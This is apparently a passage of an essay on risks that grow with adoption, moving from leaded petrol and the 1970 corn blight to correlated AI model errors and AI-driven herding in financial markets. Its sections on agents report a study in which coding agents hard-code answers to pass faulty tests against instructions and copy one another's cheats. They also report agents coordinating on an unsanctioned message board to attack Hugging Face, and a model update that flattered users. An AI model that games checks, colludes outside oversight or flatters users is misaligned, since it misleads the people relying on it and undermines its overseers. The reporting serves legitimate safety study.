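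The danger from nuclear weapons did grow as their numbers rose. A war with thousands of warheads could do far more damage than the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, and each new nuclear state adds another government that might start a nuclear war. But this danger depends on stockpiles and access, and ordinary firms and households never came to rely on nuclear weapons as they relied on petrol.

### The Collingridge dilemma

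It is difficult to act on an adoption-driven risk before adoption gets far, though that is the obvious remedy. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive.

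No regulator in 1930 could have objected to CFCs on the grounds of stratospheric chemistry, because scientists had not yet worked it out. Governments still managed to phase out the industry later, even though it had grown to global size. It helped that a small number of companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes.

The harm from leaded petrol was foreseeable early. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and before most drivers had bought leaded petrol, Clark and Henderson had described how it would expose the public to lead. Control was also feasible in 1925, when New York had a ban and the Ethyl Corporation had suspended sales.

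Alcohol was an alternative to lead as an antiknock additive. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a blend with 30% alcohol and praised it there. According to Needleman and Gee's chapter, two dozen other industrial countries routinely used antiknock additives other than lead, mostly alcohol blends. By 1925, with money invested in lead, Midgley and his superior at GM denied that any alternative existed. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol as a health hazard.

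In fairness to the 1926 committee, nobody had yet measured what small doses of lead do to a child's brain. But this ignorance lasted because the companies that sold the additive controlled the research on it. The knowledge came about 40 years late, when outsiders such as Patterson investigated and governments began to fund independent studies. It did not simply arrive with time and experience, as Collingridge's account can suggest. GM dropped its support for lead once lead threatened its catalytic converters.

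The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is weaker where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine may be hard to understand, but the pollutants in its exhaust follow known chemistry. Most successes of environmental regulation in recent decades are of this type, and the rules typically lag behind the product and then catch up. The article adds that this lag is acceptable only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or change permanently in the meantime.

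By the same account, risks are hardest to manage when they depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities. AI fits both descriptions. Chemists could measure lead in teeth and ice cores, but there is no agreed measure of how much knowledge a tax office has lost through using AI. Regulators may therefore know less about AI at a given level of adoption than their predecessors could have known about lead.

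### Hindsight and false alarms

A pattern is easy to find if you pick the cases that fit it. People remember leaded petrol and CFCs because they turned out badly. Zips and ballpoint pens also reached billions of people, but nobody studies the warnings about them. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most cases in its reports are "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody acted. It also chose authors who were substantially involved in their subjects. Needleman, for example, did the best-known early research on lead and children's IQ, and the industry attacked his character for it. He was hardly a neutral historian, but the evidence from blood samples doesn't depend on his account.

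Hand-picked cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Estimating that requires a list of warnings from before anyone knew how they would turn out. The sociologist Allan Mazur used an earlier researcher's list of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. With decades of further evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid, according to the *Resources* review of his book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

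Mazur also found that the true warnings tended to come from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions, as Molina and Rowland's did, rather than from government agents or campaigners. The amount of hype around a warning was unrelated to whether it proved true. But the list includes only technologies that somebody had publicly warned about, so it can't show how many widely used products are harmful.

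The European Environment Agency's review of false alarms is more favourable to precaution. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and concluded that only four were false alarms. These were a cancer label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, a 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case the previous year's blight returned. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled.

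The count of four out of 88 depends heavily on the definition of a false positive. A case qualified only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine therefore doesn't count, because no government restricted the vaccine, although some frightened parents refused it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for labelling highly uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real on such criteria. The objection is serious, and four out of 88 is a poor estimate of how often precaution goes wrong.

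False alarms can also kill. In 1976 a new flu strain resembling the virus behind the 1918 pandemic infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths.

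A hurried response to one danger can create another risk that grows with adoption, as this vaccine did. Its side effect could be detected only in mass use. The disease appeared in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, so a trial with 5,000 volunteers would most likely have found no cases. Among 40 million people, the same rate means 200 to 400 cases.

Kaivanto (2025) argues that moderate versions of the precautionary principle and its rival, the "innovation principle", both require regulators to weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a technology's spread against the harm of wrongly allowing it. Mazur's figures allow a rough comparison. If 18 warnings in 31 are true, heeding them all is better than ignoring them all as long as ignoring a true warning does, on average, more than 13/18 (about 72%) as much harm as heeding a false one.

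The harm from leaded petrol far outweighed the cost of restricting it, since the country could have used alcohol blends instead. Restricting a widely useful technology with no good substitute would cost much more. Mistakes also differ in how long they last. American officials dropped the swine flu programme within a year, but the decision to allow leaded petrol stood for about half a century, and McFarland and colleagues expect its effects on Americans' IQ to remain substantial in 2030.

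## Widely used models that fail together

A flaw in a widely used AI model could do its damage all at once, rather than gradually as leaded petrol did, because everyone who relies on the model is exposed to the same flaw.

Suppose a thousand hospitals use AI to set drug doses, and each hospital has a 1% chance this year of a fault that produces dangerous doses. If the hospitals' systems are independent, about ten of them will have the fault, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If all thousand use one system, there is a 99% chance that no hospital has the fault and a 1% chance that every hospital does. The average is ten in both cases, but hospitals with the fault can send their patients to other hospitals only if those hospitals don't have it too.

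A *correlated failure* is one in which many users or systems fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a cause. *Algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones, makes such failures more likely. The correlation needn't be perfect to matter. If n hospitals each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number that fail is

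np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the thousand hospitals, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when failures are independent and about 100 when every hospital shares one system. A correlation of only 0.1 between failures raises it to 32.

This risk grows with adoption even if frontier capability stops advancing, because a fault in an unchanged system affects 50 hospitals if 50 use it and a thousand if a thousand do.

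### The corn blight of 1970

American agriculture has already had a failure of this kind. To produce hybrid corn, seed companies must stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, so workers used to pull off the tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, companies avoided this work by using a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which leaves a plant without fertile pollen. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had this trait.

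Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor fungal disease, but a new strain devastated plants with the Texas trait. Farmers in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa first saw the damage in scattered fields in 1969. The next year the blight spread through the south-eastern states from late February, and wind carried its spores as far north as Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The national harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of the 4.8 billion forecast, a loss of roughly 15%, although drought caused part of it. Some farmers lost nearly their whole crop. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the cost at $1 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

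The epidemic lasted one year. Seed producers went back to corn without the Texas trait, and in 1971 growers in most regions planted 5 to 20% more resistant seed than forecasters had expected. Yields that year were the highest on record, but Bauer credits this mostly to cool, dry weather in July and August, which limited the fungus. About 55% of the acreage in the Corn Belt still had slight or mild infections, so the recovery could have been much weaker in a warm, wet summer.

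Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, describe the epidemic as an unlucky consequence of a useful technology and credit careful public research with ending it. They disagree with textbooks, which often present it as a blunder by breeders who ignored the danger of genetic uniformity. Luck certainly determined when a fungus that could exploit the trait would appear, but not how much of the crop would be exposed. There had also been warnings. The mutated strain turned up in the Philippines in 1961, according to Bruns, and Wisconsin researchers found corn with the trait susceptible to a related blight, according to UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025).

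### How a better algorithm can produce worse decisions

The corn crop did well until a new fungus arrived. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm without any such shock, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, and then, in random order, each hires the highest person on its list who is still available. A firm can have its own staff produce the ranking or buy one produced by an algorithm. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the staff do. But staff at the two firms make their mistakes independently, while two firms that buy the algorithm's ranking get the same list with the same mistakes.

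In this example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

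| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both firms switch, and each ends up with 61.8, less than the 62.1 each had when both relied on their staff.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. When both firms use the algorithm, the second takes the next name on the same list, which may badly misrank someone. Its own staff would judge the candidates afresh and might hire a strong one whom the first firm had overlooked. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% with separate staff.

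The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be worth more on average than the second candidate on the same list, which makes a new independent ranking valuable. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the earlier firm's ranking is less accurate.

Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and its own staff. By the first condition, the algorithm must then be more accurate than the staff. Let U(H) be the expected value to a firm that hires first using its staff. Let U(AH) be the expected value to a firm that hires second using its staff after a rival that used the algorithm, and U(HH) the same after a rival that used staff. Because the firm is indifferent, two firms that both use the algorithm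 get a total of U(H) + U(AH). Two firms that both use staff get U(H) + U(HH), which is more because U(HH) is larger than U(AH) by the second condition. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, a firm whose rival uses it will strictly prefer it, but the two firms together will still do worse than if both used staff.

The effect resembles Braess' paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver, but it is usually small. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one example, and in another, with three firms, the average value drops only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some standard assumptions about ranking errors there is no loss, and a much more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave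 risk to overall welfare.

This mechanism is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but it shows why adopters might not notice a problem. The first firm to switch sees its hires improve from 62.1 to 63.8, so a trial at that firm would look like a success.

### People whom every system fails

An average error rate can also hide whether the same people suffer the errors each time. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers, but if each company rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least one.

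Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named this pattern "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measured it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the adaptation method.

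Toups and colleagues looked for shared failures in commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using tests from 2020 to 2022. On one set of spoken commands, three systems misheard 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Updates seldom fixed shared failures. On average, cases that a system's competitors also got wrong made up 27% of those it could have improved on, but only 10% of those it did improve on. When Amazon updated its system for judging the tone of reviews, it fixed 78 errors that all the systems had shared and introduced 78 new ones.

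In the same study, dermatologists agreed with one another about skin images, rightly or wrongly, even more than the AI models did. Replacing dermatologists with several different models therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that more patients get no correct diagnosis.

Raghavan, who helped devise the hiring model, has since criticized the broader worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even if firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one can still be hired by another, because the top candidates will already have taken jobs and the next firm will move down the list. A single shared system may also make discrimination easier to find and fix.

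This answer works well for hiring, where applicants compete for a roughly fixed number of places, but less well where there is no such limit. For example, a bank can refuse every applicant below a certain score, and if every scanner misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient gets the diagnosis instead.

### How alike today's models are

Buying models from different companies offers little protection if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared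 with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable.

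Two other papers also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

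*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For nine AI judges with φ = 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such error.

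*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 frontier models and finds some open-ended mathematics and programming problems that all of them got wrong, but almost no such multiple-choice questions. Luck may explain part of this difference, since at least one of 67 models could easily guess the right option.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept one with probability

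p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent models with 10% error rates would both accept a false claim 1% of the time. With one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations between errors of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Those correlations would raise the 1% to about 4.2% and 3.3%. Yet mixing families reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the rate rose slightly. The accuracy of the models mattered more than their variety. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a shared error is also hard to spot, because the operator takes the two systems' agreement as confirmation.

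A serious objection to many of these measurements is that two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan adjusted for question difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), most of the excess similarity in the two leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues could identify hard questions only by seeing which ones the models missed, and when models are nearly identical, a shared blind spot looks just like a hard question. When they compared only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and the similarity emerged only as they added other companies' models. They say they can't determine which explanation is right. Whether every model failed because of a common quirk or because the case was difficult makes no difference to a patient, but it matters to anyone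 deciding whether to pay for a second, different model, which would help only with the quirk.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

AI agents can also fail together because they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with "reward hacking", which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

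Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the tests and told agents to say so if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. Those that cheated wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

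Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then placed them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic system had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The cheat spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, and that the cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which they can see even if the cheat was rejected.

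To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' previous work, unlabelled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Size alone had little effect, as only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 whose record was empty.

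The choice of model had a very large effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in every one. Fourteen of the experiments, including the networks, used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Mixing susceptible and resistant models might slow the spread, but none of the 12 networks combined them. Even the Luna agents stopped cheating when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and tested only programming.

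Something similar may have happened outside an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading through the group, but says it is unclear how strong this effect was. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion.

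### Outages and faulty updates

Other shared failures have had more ordinary causes. The best guide to how much damage they can do comes from conventional software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they had data on. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

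AI services have failed in comparable ways, with milder known effects. On 10 June 2025 a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's chips from the network, and ChatGPT was unreliable for much of the day. That November an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and many users couldn't reach ChatGPT or the social network X for several hours. Customers who had chosen two different AI companies could still have lost access to both if both relied on Cloudflare.

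A bad update can also change how a model behaves without taking it offline. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, praising poor ideas and encouraging impulsive ones. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, and the company began to withdraw the update within days, after users complained. OpenAI did not say how many people had acted on bad advice, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

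### Quick repairs, better models and the lack of a catastrophe

Defenders of shared models can reply that an AI monoculture is easy to repair. Seed producers had to grow new seed, but an AI company can replace a faulty model for all its customers within hours, as OpenAI nearly did. If there were a thousand different systems instead, the team behind each one would have to find and fix its own faults.

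However, a company can only repair a fault it has noticed. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. At the worst point, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model, but the company took weeks to identify the causes, partly because the symptoms varied and looked like normal fluctuation. Central updates can also introduce faults. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the computers that had crashed couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. Developers also can't recall models that people have downloaded.

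A shared model may also be so much better than the alternatives that its users should accept the risk of failing together. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers made the best hires when they used the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. Hedden and Raghavan add that combining many different algorithms into a single shared one could keep the benefits of variety, though they are unsure whether this is practical. The combined system could still go down for everyone at once.

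How much more reliable a shared model must be depends on how much worse simultaneous faults are than isolated ones. Suppose each of the thousand hospitals has a 1% chance of a fault each year if it runs its own system, while a shared system has a 0.1% chance of a fault that affects them all. Separate systems would then cause an average of ten hospital faults a year, and the shared system would cause one. The shared system is therefore safer unless a thousand simultaneous faults do more than ten times as much harm as a thousand isolated ones. Simultaneous errors in a billing code surely don't, but a failure that leaves every emergency department in a country without a working system might.

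None of these AI failures came close to a catastrophe. The outages affected hundreds of millions of users, most of whom waited or worked without AI for a few hours. This is some evidence against the risk, but these users could manage because they didn't yet depend on AI for most of their work. A few good years are also weak evidence that a rare shock won't happen. Farmers had planted corn with the Texas trait since the early 1960s and had no serious trouble with it until 1970.

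## AI-driven herding in financial markets

Similar AI models can cause a shared loss in a financial market even when none of them malfunctions, because every sale lowers the price at which everyone else can sell. *Herding* means that many market participants take the same position or sell at the same time. Suppose a hundred funds use AI systems that interpret news the same way. After a bad report, they all sell the same shares within an hour, and there are too few buyers at the old price. The price falls, the systems treat the fall as more bad news or as a reason to cut risk, and they sell again.

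The total fall in price depends on how much selling each fall triggers. If bad news lowers a price by 2%, and every 1% fall triggers enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, the further falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total is 4%. If every 1% fall triggers another 0.8%, the total is 10%. If every 1% fall triggers another 1%, the selling doesn't stop by itself.

Investors may herd because they copy one another or because they independently react the same way to the same information. An AI system that ignores other traders can therefore still sell at the same time as they do.

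### Simple programs in 1987 and 2010

Herding doesn't require advanced AI. In October 1987, American investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with "portfolio insurance", according to figures cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). This was a formula for selling shares as prices fell, meant to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor.

For example, a fund worth $100 million might set a floor of $80 million and keep three times the difference, $60 million, in shares. If the market falls by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and is left $14 million above its floor. The formula now allows $42 million in shares, but the fund still has $54 million, so it must sell $12 million, a fifth of what its shares were worth before the fall. If all the insured shares had been managed with this version of the formula, a 10% fall would have required sales of about $12 billion to $18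 billion.

Portfolio insurance is sensible for a single fund, but when many funds use it, their sales help cause the losses they are trying to avoid. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed, since markets also crashed in countries where few investors used it.

US regulators blamed much of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 on one fund company's program, which sold 75,000 contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few investors wanted to keep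 the contracts. Prices stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading, and most recovered within about half an hour.

Neither program could read a news report or forecast a price. The 1987 formula fits the pattern of an adoption-driven risk because it would have been harmless if only one fund had used it, and it became dangerous as more money followed it.

Neither crash was a catastrophe for society, however. The US economy kept growing after 1987. A crash does wider damage when, for instance, banks lose money on loans backed by shares and then cut lending to businesses.

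### Meng and Chen's model

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, offer a model of how this danger grows with adoption. It uses four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Adoption: the share of institutional investors that use AI | 0.70 |
| ρ | Signal correlation: how far AI systems make the same errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 |
| β | Feedback: how much of a gap between an asset's price and its underlying value feeds into that value | 0.28 |
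| λ′ | Price impact: how far an order moves the price | – |

A market fall reaches the wider economy through feedback from share prices to companies' underlying value. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each based on its business prospects, but panic selling lowers the price to $90. Lenders may then charge the company more, and its shares are worth less as collateral. With β, the fraction of the price drop that feeds back into underlying value, at 0.28, that value falls by $2.80 per share.

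Meng and Chen combine the four quantities into

r = φρβ/λ′

Here r is the fraction of each fall that returns as a further fall. The total is 1 + r + r² + … times the original fall, which adds up to a multiplier of

1/(1 − r)

We can illustrate the effect of adoption by using their values for ρ and β and assuming that λ′ is 0.5. If 10% of investors use AI, r is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.28/0.5, or about 0.03, and the multiplier is 1.03. If 70% use it, r is about 0.24 and the multiplier is 1.31. A crash that would cause investors a 10% loss without AI causes a 10.3% loss at 10% adoption and a 13.1% loss at 70% adoption.

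In the model, λ′ also falls as adoption rises, which makes r grow faster. If λ′ were 0.4 at 70% adoption, the multiplier would be 1.42. But if AI systems made independent errors (ρ = 0), or if prices had no effect on underlying values (β = 0), r would be zero, and even universal adoption would not amplify a crash.

The role of λ′ is puzzling because a higher price impact makes r smaller in this formula, whereas we might expect it to make a selling spiral worse. An order moves the price most in a thin market, with few buyers and sellers. Meng and Chen argue that price impact falls with adoption because market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, can partly predict orders that resemble one another. They describe this change as a loss of depth, but by their own definition a lower price impact means a deeper market. Kohli derives a similar multiplier in which a higher price impact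 makes the spiral worse. The extra acceleration from λ′ is therefore doubtful.

### What the portfolio data can show

Large investment managers in the United States must report their shareholdings every quarter. Meng and Chen analyzed these reports from 2013 to 2024, covering 99.5 million holdings by 10,957 managers. For managers with at least $500 million, they scored the similarity of each pair of portfolios from 0 (no shares in common) to 1 (identical proportions). The average score rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years up to 2022, with a peak of 0.131 in mid-2020, during the COVID-19 crisis. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

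Meng and Chen's estimates of φ, ρ and β give an r between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so losses in rare, severe crashes would be 18 to 54% larger than without AI. For example, a 20% fall would become a fall of 24 to 31%.

These figures are model results, not observed losses. The estimate of adoption is especially weak because it is inferred from the convergence of portfolios, which is also the effect of adoption in the model. Portfolios may also have converged because index funds all buy the same shares and a few technology companies came to make up much of the market. Meng and Chen cite an industry survey in which 91% of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to, but a fund that summarises documents with AI may still leave every trade to people.

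Meng and Chen tried to test whether AI adoption caused managers' portfolios to converge. They used the proportion of each manager's 2013–2015 portfolio invested in the 50 most widely held stocks to predict which managers would adopt AI, treating it as a sign of openness to technology. But managers who already liked popular stocks might have converged anyway. The study controlled for index investing and included six further checks. In one, the researchers replaced AI with terms such as "blockchain" and found no comparable effect. Meng and Chen call the evidence suggestive rather than definitive. The portfolio comparison ends in 2022, so it covers almost none of the period in which investors have used chatbots.

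Quarterly reports can't show whether funds sold in the same minute. The paper's figures for price movements within a day come from the model, not from trading records.

One result does fit shared errors better than a common alternative explanation, forced selling. If falling prices force investors who have borrowed money to sell, some sooner than others, their returns should diverge in a crisis. Among managers that disclosed AI use, the spread of returns was only 1.08 times as large in stressed quarters as in calm ones, compared with 1.41 times among the rest. The sample contains few stressed quarters, so this test is not very powerful.

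The evidence from banks is also indirect. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) studied 809 American financial institutions and found that they earned more when others of similar size mentioned generative AI in their filings. Kikuchi concludes that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". But a link between a bank's profits and its peers' mentions of AI doesn't show that the banks' AI systems would sell at the same time.

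### Lost skill and the way back

Meng and Chen also claim that a market would find it hard to return to human judgment. When many funds act on a forecast that a share will fall, their sales help make it fall, and the forecast looks accurate. Managers then rely more on AI, practise their own analysis less and get worse at it, which makes AI look even better. Managers who depart from what others do and lose money also risk losing their jobs.

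In the model, adoption jumps once this pressure to conform passes a tipping point. The pressure must then fall well below that point before managers go back to their own judgment, because years of reliance have made it a poorer alternative. In a simulation, the move to heavy reliance took about eight years and the return took more than 15.

Meng and Chen prove that this asymmetry can't arise in a standard model of correlated signals unless something like human skill deteriorates over time. The proof doesn't show that fund managers are actually losing skill. To support that claim, Meng and Chen draw on research about skill loss in other occupations, including among airline pilots. They acknowledge that managers may simply be delegating work they could take up again. An interruption such as Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT could help show whether managers have lost skill or are only delegating,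 because researchers could measure how quickly human forecasts recover.

Their simulation also gives a less extreme result than the theory. When it started with 10% of investors using AI, adoption levelled off at about 40%, well short of 100%.

### Which kind of similarity matters

Meng and Chen treat similarity as a single number. But two portfolios or forecasts can look different even when the systems that produced them share a blind spot. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) therefore separates how an AI system represents the market from the forecast it makes.

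Suppose two systems both reduce the market to recent prices, trading volume and company earnings. One gives most weight to prices and the other to earnings, so their forecasts often differ. If trouble starts in an obscure part of the credit market, neither represents it, and both miss the danger. Qiu and Han write each forecast as

f(S) = θ · h(S)

where S is the state of the market, h turns it into features and θ weights them. Two systems can have different θ but nearly the same h.

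They hypothesize that markets become fragile when traders' representations are similar enough, even if not identical. They propose to test this by comparing two groups of simulated traders. In calm times, forecasts would vary by the same amount within each group, but the traders' representations would be similar in one group and diverse in the other. The draft describes this experiment but reports no results. If the hypothesis is right, measures based on portfolios could underestimate the danger.

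*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) questions whether similarity always makes markets less stable. In its model, investment funds use algorithms to predict how American interest rates and local conditions will affect emerging economies. If the funds' errors are independent, they cancel out and the funds together predict these effects accurately, but shared errors make their combined lending swing more. Raising the shared portion of the error variance from 20% to 80% doubles the swings (√(0.8/0.2) = 2).

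The effect also depends on the state of the economy. In calm times, local information is reliable, and funds with moderately similar models can still steady the flow of money. In a crisis, that information gets worse, and the same funds amplify the outflow. In the risk function R(c, a), ∂R/∂a could therefore be negative in most years but positive during crises.

Toledo and colleagues tested this on share investment in 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. Herding made a large difference in stressed quarters but no detectable difference in calm ones. The data fit an effect that appears in crises, but don't show a calming effect in the other quarters, which would make it change sign. The result was no longer statistically significant when the test left out the 2008–09 crisis or defined crises by calendar year instead of market volatility.

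The study also provides little direct evidence about AI. It measures "algorithmic" herding by how closely a country's cross-border bank positions follow the global average, regardless of whether people or algorithms made the decisions. Toledo and colleagues' reading of the negative coefficient also contradicts their own definition. They define a positive interest-rate surprise as looser American policy, so a negative coefficient would mean an outflow after looser policy, but they read it as an outflow after tighter policy.

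### When different providers don't help

If shared models cause herding, one remedy is to make investors use models from different companies. Kohli tested this in a simulation of AI agents that manage many clients' savings. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% had used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22% had used them to help with portfolio decisions.

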